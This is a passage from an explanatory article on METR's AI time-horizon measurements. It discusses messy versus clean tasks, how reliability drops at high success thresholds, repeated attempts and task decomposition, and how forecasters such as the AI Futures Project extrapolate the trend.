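METR's tasks come with clear instructions and a program that scores the answer, which most jobs lack. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes while the agent works, and found that models did worse on messier tasks of the same length. But models were improving about as fast on the messier half as on the cleaner half, which is the best reply to the objection that METR's tasks differ from real jobs. Even the messy tasks had automatic scoring, however, and METR later found that success rates drop substantially when people judge the whole result.

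The November update included tasks that depend on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues did find progress on hard-to-score tasks. But there is no doubling time for such work, so a forecast of 167 hours on METR's checkable tasks doesn't show when AI will be able to complete a month of open-ended research.

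Reliability is easier to quantify. Kwa and colleagues fitted a curve with a fivefold gap between the 50% and 80% time horizons, which implies that the 99% time horizon is about 1/200 of the 50% one. For a model with a 50% time horizon of 27 hours, the 99% time horizon is about eight minutes. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers a different pattern, in which the chance of success halves each time the task gets longer by a fixed amount, the half-life. A half-life of 27 hours would give 99% success at 23 minutes. But it would also make the gap between the 50% and 80% time horizons only threefold, while the gap in the data is four- to sixfold.

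METR doesn't report a 99% time horizon because a few broken tasks would be enough to distort it. It expects the 99% horizon to follow a similar trend, since the 50% and 80% horizons doubled at nearly the same rate. If so, models will still reach high reliability on tasks of a given length, but later. A two-hundredfold increase takes about 7.7 doublings, or a bit over two years at the fast rate.

Companies can also run a model several times and keep an answer that passes a check. If attempts were independent, five with a 50% chance of success each would produce at least one success 97% of the time. But GPT-5 failed every time on about a third of the tasks near its time horizon, so repeating those would have wasted money.

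Growth could be faster if AI agents could divide long projects as well as people do. Cotra doubts that there are many true year-long tasks, because people usually split a long project into parts that take a few weeks. With that ability, a model with an 80-hour time horizon might make progress on projects of any length. She thinks this probably won't fully work, since dividing a six-month project cleanly enough could itself take two months. METR's rules already exclude the simplest case by counting a thousand one-hour problems as a thousand short tasks.

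### Forecasts built on the trend

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, has relied on time horizons more publicly than most. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the group calling them "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs." In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, the group judged that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. Before that update, the group's most bullish forecaster had given a 50% chance of such AI arriving before 2029.

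At the fast rate, the best public models would reach time horizons of about 100 hours by the middle of 2027 and 300 by the end of the year. To predict when AI could replace top researchers, a forecaster also has to decide how long a time horizon is enough, at what reliability, and how much to add for untidy work, none of which can be determined from METR's data. The forecasting group moved its dates mainly because it estimated that AI was already speeding up research at one company, so its forecast depends on more than extrapolating the trend in time horizons.

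The straight line also has less support than Moore's law did. Transistor counts doubled about every two years for decades before the growth slowed, whereas the doubling time for time horizons has roughly halved since 2024. A forecaster has to decide whether the doubling time will stay at 3.6 months, keep falling or go back up. AI companies have no shared roadmap like the chip industry's to set the pace, and METR measures their models only after they are built.

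They do share a training method that works best where a program can check the answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.
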